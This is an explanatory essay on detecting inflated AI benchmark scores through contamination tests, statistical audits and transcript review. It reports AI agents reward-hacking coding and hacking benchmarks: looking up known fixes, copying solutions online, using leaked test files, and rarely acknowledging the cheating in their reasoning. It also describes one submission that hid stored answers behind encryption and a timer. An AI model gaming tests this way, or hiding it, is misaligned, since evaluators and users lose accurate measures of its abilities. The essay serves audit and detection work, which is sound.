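A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 5th the next gets 1.81. A class that falls from the 95th to the 60th, as might happen after a year with a gifted teacher, gets 1.06.

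The other signal was odd strings of answers, which they measured in four ways. They found the least likely block of identical answers in each class, such as a run of correct answers to the last and hardest questions from half the pupils. They measured how similar the pupils' answers were overall, and whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions. They also calculated a person-fit statistic for the whole class, comparing its pupils with others who had the same scores to see whether the class had missed easy questions and got hard ones right.

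Across most of the range, classes with odder answers were only slightly more likely to have a large, short-lived gain. Among the classes with the oddest answers, such gains became far more common. Jacob and Levitt treated the nearly flat trend as the pattern for honest classes, extended it to the classes with the oddest answers, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classes each year.

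They then tested the method on simulated cheating. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of a class, it caught 4% of cases. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it caught just over half. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers whose pupils had made the same gains honestly. The method was thus more than 25 times as likely to flag the heavier cheating as a good teacher with equal gains, but it missed most moderate cheating.

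In spring 2002, the school system let them retest over 100 classes under controlled conditions a few weeks after the official test. The table shows the average gain since spring 2001, first on the official test and then on the retest.

| Classes | Reading, official | Reading, retest | Maths, official | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and odd answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
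| Odd answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without odd answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | not retested | 16.9 | not retested |

The classes with both large gains and unusual answers lost their excess gains, while those with large gains but ordinary answers kept nearly all of theirs. The school system used the results to begin disciplinary action against several teachers, principals and other staff.

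Incentives also affected cheating. From 1996, Chicago put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it later held back pupils in some grades who scored too low. Cheating then became more common in weak classes but not in average or strong ones. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the policy of holding pupils back raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat.

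### From pupils to models

A developer's model can be tested much like a Chicago class. A retest on fresh items replaces the 2002 retest, and a successor model or a new version of the benchmark replaces the next year's test. The most useful part of the method is that it combines signals. If an odd answer pattern occurs in 60% of contaminated models and 10% of clean ones, its likelihood ratio is 6. If a sharp drop on fresh items occurs at the same rates, and the two signals are independent within each group, finding both gives a ratio of 36.

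Jacob and Levitt could compare a class with about a thousand others in the same grade, but a benchmark may have answers from only a few dozen models. With so few models, estimates of difficulty and discrimination are unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. Without a statistical correction, those items kept only 28% to 38% of their discrimination in the other half on the two benchmarks the paper reports.

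Person-fit also assumes that the questions are sound, and many benchmark questions are not. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a question with the answer "$5" whose grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". A strong model that writes "$5.00" fails this question while weaker models pass it, so it appears to pass hard questions and fail easy ones even though it has not cheated.

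Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to find such items. In a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, their method flags unusual columns, whereas person-fit flags unusual rows. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that get an item right should, on average, do better on the rest, so the item's correlation with the total score should be positive. If the correlation is near zero or negative, the method flags the item for expert review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged items had evident flaws.

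On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reviewers marked 88 of 997 items as invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom before the correction and second from the top afterwards. An investigator who ran a person-fit test on the uncorrected items could easily have suspected an honest model. Contamination can also make a sound question look faulty, if a weak model has memorised a hard item. An investigator should have someone read the odd items before drawing conclusions about any model.

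Items with wrong answer keys can also help to show contamination, because a wrong key is hard to reach by reasoning. Suppose that ten multiple-choice items have wrong keys, and that clean models choose the wrong key 10% of the time while a model that has memorised the benchmark does so 60% of the time. Choosing the wrong key on six of the ten items is then about 1,800 times as likely for a model that has memorised the benchmark as for a clean one. The 10% should come from other models' answers to the same items, since an ambiguous question can lead different models to the same mistake.

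An investigator who has the item texts can also check which questions are on the web. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, does this with a search engine and an AI judge. Its developers found that treating any Google result as a sign of exposure worked slightly better than using their best judge, GPT-5. The investigator can then compare a model's scores on exposed and unexposed items, again using other models as controls. Exposure is often correlated with difficulty, so a gap that every model shares is not evidence about any one developer.

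### Testing the model's probabilities

Some tests require the model itself. A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to each possible next token, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has trained on. For a text of T tokens, the basic measure is

average log-likelihood = (1/T) Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it).

An investigator calculates this for the benchmark items and for comparable texts that the model can't have seen. Some variants concentrate on the least probable tokens, and others compare the model with a second one that has not seen the items. Many commercial services reveal few or none of these probabilities, but an outsider can still ask a model to complete an item from its opening words. OpenAI used a similar method to show that three leading models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified.

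Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detection methods on models they had deliberately contaminated. Each method scored every item for signs that the model had trained on it. Given one item the model had trained on and one it hadn't, several simple methods scored the first higher about 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A method that assumes access to the kind of data used in training reached 89%.

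A short period of further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises problems and receives rewards for correct answers, made every detection method worse on average but left much of the inflated score in place. The researchers also contaminated models that were already good at reasoning, as the last step of their training, and most methods then did little better than guessing. These models had also become more confident on unseen items that resembled the leaked ones, so leaked and unseen items looked alike.

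Many current models go through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so a negative result from a likelihood test means little for them. A positive result is still evidence, and averaging scores over many questions makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a method ranks seen items above unseen ones 73% of the time and its scores follow a normal distribution. If a model has seen all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, its average familiarity score will differ from that of 198 unseen questions by nearly nine standard errors. If it has seen only a tenth of them, the difference is less than one standard error. Even a weak method that ranks items correctly 55% of the time gives a difference of about 1.8 standard errors when every question has leaked. This only works if the comparison questions are as similar as possible in style, length and age, because averaging over 198 questions also makes the test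 more sensitive to any other difference between the sets.

### Exact copies and paraphrases in training data

The most direct test is to search the training data, which only a few developers publish. The usual method looks for runs of consecutive words that also appear in a benchmark. It catches verbatim copies but misses paraphrases. "A train travels 120 km in two hours. What is its average speed?" and "How fast is a locomotive going if it needs two hours for 120 kilometres?" share no run of words longer than two, but training on one also prepares a model for the other. Researchers call such paraphrases in training data soft contamination.

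Spiesberger and colleagues searched the data used to train Olmo 3 for texts equivalent to benchmark problems, covering 1% of the main training data and all of the data from the later stages. They found the closest matches with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A language model then judged whether each match was the same problem. For 78% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming tasks, they found at least one equivalent text. Their definition of equivalence is broad and includes texts that cover only part of a problem.

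The researchers also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic's 1,000 logic puzzles in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, even though the developers had tried to remove benchmark items. The developers had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic. For a set of murder mysteries, the researchers found no duplicates of either kind.

To see whether this matters, they trained a model on a mix of clean data and a realistic share of paraphrased benchmark items. Its benchmark performance rose by around 15%. Some of the overlap may be coincidental, because two people can write much the same exercise without copying each other. A paraphrase in the training data therefore shows that a model may have had help, but not that anyone took the item from the benchmark.

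### The Soofi S incident

In July 2026 a German research consortium released Soofi S, a language model trained on about 27 trillion tokens, with a detailed account of its training data. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported that Soofi S scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nemotron 3 Nano, the Nvidia model whose architecture it copied. Within two weeks, the consortium withdrew the GPQA scores in a revised report.

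The leak came from QA-base, a small dataset that the team added late in training to familiarise the model with test formats. It was supposed to contain paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. Benchmarks are often divided into splits, one for training and one for testing. GPQA has only test questions, but Hugging Face, the website that hosts it, labels them "train" by default. The team's software chose splits by name, so it took the test questions, including the Diamond set, and paraphrased them in both languages.

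Outsiders who examined the published dataset spotted the GPQA questions and told Droste and colleagues, who confirmed the finding and then checked the other sources in QA-base. The same mistake had let in three more benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. The team had not reported scores on any of them.

The team had monitored the model's benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. In the later part of training, the GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4% (from 64 to 86 correct answers out of 198). Over the same period, the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points and the score on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, rose by 9.0. If those gains ended at the final published scores, the log-odds rose by 0.47 for GPQA Diamond, 0.44 for MMLU-STEM and 0.81 for HumanEval, so GPQA Diamond does not stand out on that scale either.

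The training design explains why there was no jump. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data in that phase, and the team mixed all its sources evenly throughout, so the model trained on the leaked questions a few at a time over several trillion tokens. A jump could have come only at the start of the phase. The team also switched to better data then and began lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of data changes the model, so a jump would have had several innocent explanations.

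A training curve is therefore weak evidence in either direction. A smooth curve is nearly as likely with diluted contamination as without it, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A steep rise can also occur without contamination. Olmo 3's score on ZebraLogic rose 10.4 points, from 18% to 28.4%, in a training stage in which Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates, then 4.5 points, to 32.9%, in the stage that contained them.

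A comparison with Nemotron 3 Nano would have given a better hint. Soofi S and Nemotron differ by at most 1.8 points on six English knowledge and reasoning benchmarks that remain in the revised report, but they differed by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. Two equally able models would differ by that much at most about one time in twenty. Still, the gap would only have been a reason to look more closely, because Soofi S also leads Nemotron by 15 to 17 points on two mathematics benchmarks that the team did not find to be contaminated.

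An investigator could run a stronger test by scoring copies of the model saved at different points in training on both the original GPQA questions and new ones of the same kind. A gap between the two scores that widens as the model sees more of the leaked data would suggest contamination. The Soofi team has promised to release some of these copies. Without such a test, nobody knows how many of the 22 additional correct answers came from the leak.

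The team removed GPQA from its evaluation and recalculated the averages for all 16 models. The averages went up because the benchmarks it withdrew were hard, but the team says the rankings did not change. It also released a corrected version of QA-base and addressed the cause of the leak by replacing the selection by name with a list of approved training splits. It now checks its training data for runs of words that match its benchmarks, though that would probably have missed this leak, since the GPQA questions were paraphrases.

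The Decoder reports that Ellamind, a company in the consortium, tested the model on questions the company had kept private and confirmed the results. Ellamind is not an independent evaluator, but the consortium has also released about 152,000 individual results that outsiders can check.

### How the questions got in

The developers provided the explanation of the cause, and outsiders can verify part of it. The label on GPQA and the dataset in which outsiders found the questions are both public. Anyone can check whether the four benchmarks that leaked have no split meant for training, and whether choosing splits by name would have let in exactly those four. There is no public record of what the people building the dataset knew in the spring of 2026.

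No contamination test can show why the paraphrases were in the file. The software may have misread a label, as the team says. A researcher may have noticed that GPQA had no training questions and let it through, or someone may have wanted a higher score. All three would have put the same paraphrases in the same file, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1.

Jacob and Levitt could not tell whether a teacher had altered the answer sheets, read out the answers or taught from a leaked exam, but hardly anyone does these things by accident, so evidence of cheating was also evidence of intent. Test questions often leak into a model's training data by accident, so evidence that the model has seen them is much weaker evidence of intent.

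Two facts outside the tests make deliberate inflation of the Soofi S score less likely. Three other benchmarks also leaked, which would not have helped someone trying to raise the published scores, and the team published the dataset, which such a person would have had good reason to withhold. The inflation was still negligent by the team's own account, since Droste and colleagues accept that they were responsible for checking that a split labelled "train" was a training split. Deciding whether it was worse than negligent would require the project's code history and messages from before the release.

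## Reading the transcripts of AI agents

The training data for Soofi S contained the GPQA questions. An AI agent can also find answers during the test, using its command line or web connection. So a score may be inflated because the developer was careless or deceitful, or because the model found a loophole and the people who published the score didn't notice.

In 2026 Terminal-Bench wrote a version of this distinction into its leaderboard rules. The rules define reward hacking as something the model does, and cheating as the submitter altering the benchmark to help its agent or giving the agent information about particular tasks. A reward-hacked run scores zero, and the rest of the submission stands. If a submission involves cheating, the maintainers remove it immediately and decide case by case whether the company may submit again. The definition of cheating doesn't mention intent, so a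 submitter who accidentally gives the agent answers has still cheated.

Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript of every passing run and has an AI judge read them all. Submitters can challenge its findings.

### How a transcript audit works

An audit concentrates on the passing runs, because only they add to the score. The auditor takes all of them or a random sample. A language model compares each transcript with a written list of forbidden shortcuts, people check the runs it flags, and the auditor recalculates the score.

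A list of cheating behaviors has to exclude ordinary work. Looking up a general technique is normal, but searching for the published solution to the exact task is cheating. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as cheating only if the transcript and grading record establish that the benchmark left a shortcut open, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. A run in which the agent opens a hidden answer file but submits its own work doesn't count.

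*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate audit. The researchers, who work at the AI security company Dreadnode, gave 22 models 23 puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark in which the agent must find a hidden string. Each model attempted every puzzle under three sets of instructions: one that didn't mention cheating, one that asked for a legitimate solution, and one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Of the 1,518 runs, the researchers discarded 23 in which one model had barely acted.

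A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every transcript. The researchers checked several hundred by hand and found that the judge overlooked cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, and the average transcript had about 111. They added a program that searched for signs of cheating, such as a web query naming the competition a puzzle came from, and deliberately made it flag too much. The judge then reviewed the cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that were still unresolved.

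An audit should examine what the agent did, not rely on asking the model whether it cheated. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. An audit can still miss cheating if the harness didn't record everything. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), an automatic detector flagged 10 of the 11 runs that another benchmark's own audit had ruled to be cheating. It missed the other because the incriminating script was never recorded.

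### The judge's error rates

People need to read a random sample of the runs the judge passed as clean, because checking only the flagged runs will catch its false alarms but not the cheating it missed. Suppose an agent passes 400 of 500 items. The judge flags 60 of those passes, and people confirm that 50 are hacked. They then read a random 80 of the other 340 and find four more hacked runs, or 5%. That implies about 17 among the 340, so about 67 of the 400 passes are hacked, and the score falls from 80% to about 67%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the 5% rate runs from 1.4% to 12.3%, so the corrected score could be from 62% to 69%.

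An auditor can instead measure the judge's errors on a separate set of runs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Here, sensitivity is the share of hacked runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of clean runs that it doesn't flag:

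true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Shao and colleagues published enough to try it. They labelled 53 runs on Frontier Science, a benchmark whose problems come from published papers. In 38 of them the agent had copied from the source paper, and the judge caught 29, a sensitivity of 76%. It wrongly flagged two of 12 clean runs, a specificity of 83%. (In the other three, the model had recalled the answer from memory.) Across the whole audit the judge flagged 331 of 494 passing runs, or 67%. The formula gives

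(0.670 + 0.833 − 1) / (0.763 + 0.833 − 1) = 0.84.

The correction raises the estimate because the judge missed more cases of cheating than it wrongly flagged. Lee and colleagues' interval, which accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the flagged share, runs from 63% to 100%. About nine tenths of the variance comes from having only 50 usable labelled runs, so labelling more runs would narrow the interval far more than judging more transcripts.

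The agents passed 51% of their attempts on Frontier Science. Subtracting the flagged runs leaves 17%. Subtracting the corrected share leaves 8%, with a range from 0% to 19%.

Error rates measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. Shao and colleagues' method flagged none of 820 runs from five other benchmarks, but it would have raised about 137 false alarms if it had wrongly flagged clean runs there as often as it did on Frontier Science. False alarms matter most where cheating is rare. If 1% of runs are hacked, and a judge catches 76% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, nearly nine in ten of its flags will be false.

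### Scoring zero or running again

Terminal-Bench gives hacked runs a zero. This penalty doesn't show what the model would have scored without the loophole, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out on its own.

The difference can be very large. In an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor, described in Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, another bug-fixing benchmark, without being told which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the known fix from the web or from the project's stored history. Scoring those runs as zero would lower the published score from 87.1% to about 32%. When Cursor removed the project history, blocked nearly all web access and reran the benchmark, the model scored 73.0%.

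If the agent still solved everything it had solved honestly the first time, it must also have solved about three quarters of the problems it had previously looked up. The re-run gives the better estimate of benchmark inflation, here about 14 points, although its score may be slightly too low because it also cut off legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

IQuestLab reported that its coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to the review *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the company had used outdated copies of the test environment, which let the model see later changes to each project's code, including the fix. IQuestLab re-ran the benchmark in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

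Outsiders had found the problem by reading transcripts that IQuestLab itself released. In 24.4% of them, the agent had searched the project history for the answer. With one transcript per item, that is 122 runs, but the corrected score is only 26 items (5.2 points) lower. If each score came from a single run, the gap has a standard error of 1.8 points by Wang's estimate of run-to-run noise, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 comparisons.

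The outdated environment is weak evidence about IQuestLab's motives, because other developers made the same mistake. Jain notes that Cursor's own copies predated the repair by SWE-bench's maintainers. Poolside, another developer of coding models, reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that it found unpruned project history in its test environments. It noticed because its model's score jumped on one benchmark and not on others. After closing the loophole, Poolside kept reading samples and found other hacks that it couldn't prevent by repairing the benchmark.

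IQuestLab could have caught its error before publishing by reading a few transcripts. If a quarter of them showed the agent looking up the fix, a random sample of ten would have had a 94% chance of including at least one. Probably nobody read them, which would be negligence. Releasing the transcripts also makes it less likely that the inflation was deliberate, as publishing the dataset did for Soofi S.

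Companies fail to report audits so often that the omission is weak evidence against any one of them. Kouremetis and colleagues read the model reports of the seven developers in their study. Four evaluate hacking ability, and none of the four reported checking the results for cheating. Anthropic had excluded cheated runs from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores, but did not report doing the same for its hacking scores.

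### Why audits disagree

Three audits of Cybench found cheating rates that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched old transcripts at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues audited several agent benchmarks in 2026, and Kouremetis and colleagues cite the Cybench result from that work.

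| Audit of Cybench | Share involving cheating | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Hamin and Edelman | 0.3% | All runs |
| Stein and colleagues | 3.4% (16 of 464) | Successful runs |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | 37.1% (78 of 210) | Successful runs with no instruction about cheating |

Part of the gap between Dreadnode's 37.1% and Hamin and Edelman's 0.3% comes from how the percentages were calculated. The 37.1% covers only the one-third of Dreadnode's runs in which the instructions didn't mention cheating. Successful cheating occurred in 15.4% of all runs in that condition, which is the figure to compare with the 0.3%.

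Instructions had a large effect on how often agents cheated. When Kouremetis and colleagues asked for a legitimate solution, the share of passes that involved cheating fell to 14.7%, and the stern warning cut it to 5.9%. Jain found that attempts became more frequent when the prompt told the model to work without stopping. An investigator should therefore use the developer's own prompt, since an audit under different instructions measures different behaviour.

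The audits also covered different models. Three of NIST's four Cybench cases came from GPT-5 and one from o3, both OpenAI models, and NIST found none in the other models it tested. On SWE-bench Pro, closing the loopholes lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than a point and Opus 4.8 Max's by 14.1 points. Newer models do not always cheat more, however, and neither AISI nor Kouremetis and colleagues found a consistent link between capability and cheating.

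The definition of cheating matters as much. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search for a puzzle's solution as cheating, even if the agent found nothing, while Stein and colleagues counted only cases where the agent obtained a solution. Under the broader rule, a model can search for a solution, find nothing, solve the puzzle itself and still have its pass recorded as cheated. When given no instruction about cheating, GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them cleanly, which Kouremetis and colleagues call fivefold inflation. But GPT-5.4 solved nine puzzles cleanly when asked to be legitimate and seven under the stern warning, so its real ability was probably much closer to ten than to two.

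The averages across all models show the same pattern. Without anti-cheating instructions, the pass rate was 41.5% and the clean rate 26.1%, a gap of 15 points. With each of the two instructions, the clean rate rose, to 36.0% and 34.4%, which suggests that cheating added 5 to 7 points to the original pass rate. Each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and the researchers estimate that chance can move a model's result by about four puzzles, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for any single model.

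Results for the same model vary with the tasks and rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 on AISI's hacking tasks, which have explicit rules. Kouremetis and colleagues recorded attempts by the same model on 56.5% of puzzles without instructions, 30.4% with the polite request and 8.7% with the warning.

Some audits also start from runs that already looked suspicious. Shao and colleagues found shortcuts in 21.7% of the SWE-bench Verified transcripts they selected this way, but that figure isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark. Hamin and Edelman describe their results as lower bounds, as does AISI, because their tools will have missed some cases.

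### The submissions Terminal-Bench named

Terminal-Bench's announcement of its new rules listed four incidents involving three companies. In each, the agent had help that the benchmark did not allow.

OpenBlock Labs was responsible for two of them, both involving its agent OB-1. In the first, in September 2025, OB-1 took first place with altered time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that the company had set a 30-minute limit for every task, although most tasks allowed five. OpenBlock said it had not known that this was forbidden. The maintainers believed the company, clarified their documentation and asked for a new submission. OB-1 was back in first place a day after they published their explanation.

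The second incident came in March 2026. Terminal-Bench says that OB-1's program contained encrypted solutions to benchmark tasks. Terminal-Bench removed the agent from the leaderboard and reports that OpenBlock has since apologised publicly.

*How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* (Monk Z, 2026) gives a more detailed account based on an archived copy of the software. Monk Z makes a competing agent, Ante, and so has an interest in the outcome, but others can check the archived copy. By this account, the package held solutions to 48 tasks, recorded between 24 February and 6 March, and the submission appeared on 7 March. The agent used a scrambled model name to identify which recording to read. A timer then delayed the end of each run so that it took between 0.8 and 1.5 times as long as the original recording. Terminal-Bench's statement does not mention the timer.

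Pilot, an agent from QuantFlow, uploaded the test files for each task during its setup. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its automated testing code for the submission. ForgeCode's agent began each task by writing itself a file of notes, and in several runs it copied a solution from the internet into that file.

| Submission | Tied to particular tasks? | Signs of concealment | Earlier warning? | Penalty |
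|---|---|---|---|---|
| OB-1, 2025 | No, one limit for all tasks | None reported | No | Score withheld until resubmission |
| OB-1, 2026 | Yes, stored solutions | Encryption and, according to Monk Z, a timer | Yes, about time limits | Removed |
| Pilot | Yes, each task's test files | None reported | None reported | Removed, invited to resubmit |
| ForgeCode | Yes, solutions found online | None reported | None reported | Affected runs scored zero |

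Concealment most clearly separates the second OB-1 case from the others. OpenBlock (2025) advertised OB-1's "persistent agentic memory", and an agent that remembers past work might innocently carry old solutions into a new test. But memory would not explain a disguised model name or a timer that makes a fast run look slow. If Monk Z's account is right, someone expected the maintainers to look at the running times and wanted to mislead them.

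Specificity to the test is informative but less decisive. The 30-minute limit gave OB-1 more time on 75 tasks, the same time on two and less on three, which looks more like one setting applied to every task than an attempt to get the most out of each. Pilot's files were specific to each task, but a script that copies every folder would include them without anyone choosing them. Recording and packaging solutions to 48 tasks takes deliberate work, but it could begin as ordinary debugging.

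Breaking another rule after a warning also counts against OpenBlock, but less heavily than breaking the same rule twice would. The 2025 warning concerned time limits, not stored answers, but it gave the company notice that the maintainers examined entries and expected every agent to work under the same conditions.

None of these three features is visible in the score. An agent earns the same point for passing a task with a stored solution, a leaked test file or extra time as for solving it honestly, so the investigator has to look at the software, the transcripts and the correspondence. For example, the investigator can check QuantFlow's explanation against the history of its testing code. The accident is plausible if the step that copies the test files was there before the company prepared its submission. If the step first appeared in the submission, the company would need a different explanation.

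## Asking whether the errors favour the developer and follow its incentives

A single error, such as an outdated test environment or a batch of leaked test files, seldom shows whether the people responsible were careless or deceitful. Several errors by one developer are more informative, because honest mistakes should lower scores as well as raise them. A grading bug, for example, can mark right answers wrong as easily as wrong answers right. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) recommends a similar check to universities, in which a committee facing many allegations could examine whether most of the errors "effectively changed the data to fit the hypothesis".

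### The sign test

Suppose that each of n independent errors is as likely to help the developer as to hurt it. The probability that k or more of them help is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k errors from n. If nine errors out of ten helped, P is 11/1,024, or 1.1%. Eight out of ten gives 5.5%. With fewer than five errors, P cannot fall below 5% even if all of them helped.

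The investigator should count each cause once, however many scores it affected. For example, a single mistake let GPQA and three other benchmarks into Soofi S's training data, and it counts as one error. An error that lowers a rival's score in the developer's own table counts as helping the developer. A list of errors drawn from public criticism will lean towards inflation whatever the company did, because critics and competitors look for inflated scores and have little reason to complain that a company undersold its model.

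Innocent errors don't always raise and lower scores equally often. If a grader gets a random 5% of its grades wrong and a model truly solves 80% of the items, the grader wrongly fails 4% of all items and wrongly passes 1%, so the published score is 77%. Random grading errors lower any score above 50% and raise any score below it. Errors that mostly raise a strong model's scores are therefore a little more surprising than the sign test implies.

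### Lopsided errors in psychology and accounting

In other fields, large collections of errors lean towards the results that suit the people who made them. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) used a program called statcheck to recalculate more than 250,000 p-values from the test results printed beside them. In 3,581 cases the reported and recalculated values fell on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. This happened to 1.56% of the results reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as non-significant.

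The paper's counts for each journal work out to about 3,080 doubtful claims of significance and about 510 doubtful claims of non-significance. A simple sign test on these totals would overstate the evidence against chance, because psychologists report nearly four times as many significant results as non-significant ones, so typing errors alone would produce more mistakes among the significant ones. If typing errors were equally common in both groups, there would be about 1,920 doubtful claims of significance, which leaves about 1,160 to explain.

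Nuijten and colleagues offer three explanations. Researchers may round p-values down on purpose, as about 20% of psychologists admitted to doing in an earlier survey. They may fail to double-check results that match their expectations. Or they may err equally in both directions, while journals prefer to publish the errors that produce significance. Only the first involves intent, and they write that "our data do not speak to the causes". In a later essay, *Preventing statistical errors in scientific journals* (2016), Nuijten calls the journals' preference the most prominent of the possible causes.

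Company accounts are a closer parallel to benchmark scores, because money depends on them and companies often have to correct them in public. Kinney and Martin (1994), in *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial-Reporting*, reviewed data from more than 1,500 audits and found that the auditors' corrections overwhelmingly lowered earnings. On average, the corrections in an audit totalled two to eight times the smallest amount that would count as a material misstatement.

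Few of these errors seem to be fraud. In *The Changing Nature and Consequences of Public Company Financial Restatements*, Scholz (2008) studied 6,633 corrections to published accounts made between 1997 and 2006 by public companies that report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

| Year | Corrections | Lowered reported income | Involved fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 90 | 79% | 29% |
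| 2001 | 484 | 90% | 8% |
| 2006 | 1,577 | 89% | 2% |
| All ten years | 6,633 | 88% | 5% |

The lean towards favourable errors grew as fraud became a smaller share of the cases, which suggests that fraud was not the main reason for it.

Scholz's counts limit how much the direction of one error can show. If all 350 corrections involving fraud lowered income, then so did 5,456 of the other 6,283, or 87%. A correction that lowers income is therefore at most 1.15 times as likely under fraud as under error. Ten independent corrections that all lowered income would give a ratio of at most about 4, although a sign test would give a p-value of about one in a thousand. Scholz identified fraud from enforcement releases, indictments and companies' admissions, and will have missed some. Using a different database, Karpoff, Koester and colleagues (2014) found in *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct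 Research* that about one correction in ten led to fraud charges. Doubling Scholz's number of frauds to roughly match that share would raise the maximum ratio for one correction only to 1.16.

Accounting researchers therefore use other evidence to separate errors from deliberate misstatements, which they call irregularities. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2008) classified corrections by reading companies' announcements and drawing on the advice that lawyers, auditors and regulators give boards on how to respond to suspected deliberate misreporting. Shareholders filed fraud lawsuits after most of the irregularities but only one of the errors. Share prices fell by an average of 14% after irregularities and 2% after errors. The lawsuits and price falls are not fully independent checks on the classification, because the lawyers and investors had read the same announcements.

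Hennes and colleagues have published a free dataset of corrections classified in this way. Nobody seems to have built one for AI benchmarks, but an investigator could sort corrections by similar signs, such as whether the company quietly regraded its answers, hired outside investigators or dismissed someone, as Baidu did in 2015.

### Checking harder when the result disappoints

The main objection to the sign test is that people look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. Suppose a team makes 20 independent errors, ten that lower its score and ten that raise it. The engineers check the logs when a score is bad, so they catch nine of the ten errors that lower it. They are satisfied when a score is good, and they catch only two of the ten that raise it. The published results then contain one score-lowering error and eight score-raising ones, so 89% of the remaining errors favour the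 developer even though none was deliberate.

In general, if a team catches a share c₋ of score-lowering errors and a share c₊ of score-raising ones, and makes both kinds equally often,

share of surviving errors that raise the score = (1 − c₊) / [(1 − c₊) + (1 − c₋)].

Suppose a team's errors are equally likely to raise or lower its score, but it catches 90% of the unfavourable ones and only 20% of the favourable ones. The favourable share of the errors that survive is then 0.80/0.90, or about 89%. In a sign test on ten errors, nine or more would be favourable 69% of the time for this team, compared with 1.1% if both kinds were equally likely to survive. An investigator would need 26 errors, all in the developer's favour, before the team's uneven checking had less than a 5% chance of producing the pattern. Looking for a majority of favourable errors, as the Office of Research Integrity suggests,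 is therefore far too weak a test to separate this team from a dishonest one.

Two errors in the Soofi S project show how this can happen. The harness originally cut off each answer at the first blank line or after 1,024 tokens, so models were often stopped before they gave a final answer to a hard mathematics problem. Droste and colleagues report that under these settings Soofi S scored 9.8% on the Minerva-500 mathematics test and Nemotron 3 Nano, which shares its architecture, scored 5.6%. After the team removed the blank-line rule, raised the limit to 4,096 tokens and re-ran every model, Soofi S scored 79.4% and Nemotron 64.0%. The other error, a leak that may have raised the GPQA score, stayed in place until outsiders found it.

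The two errors also differed in size. The harness fault lowered Soofi S's score by about 70 points, and any team would question a score of 9.8% from a model that solves 86% of school mathematics problems. The GPQA score rose by only 11 points, and too gradually to attract the team's attention. It counts in the team's favour that it re-ran Nemotron as well as its own model after finding the harness fault. If it had re-run only its own model, its table would have shown a lead of 74 points over Nemotron instead of 15.

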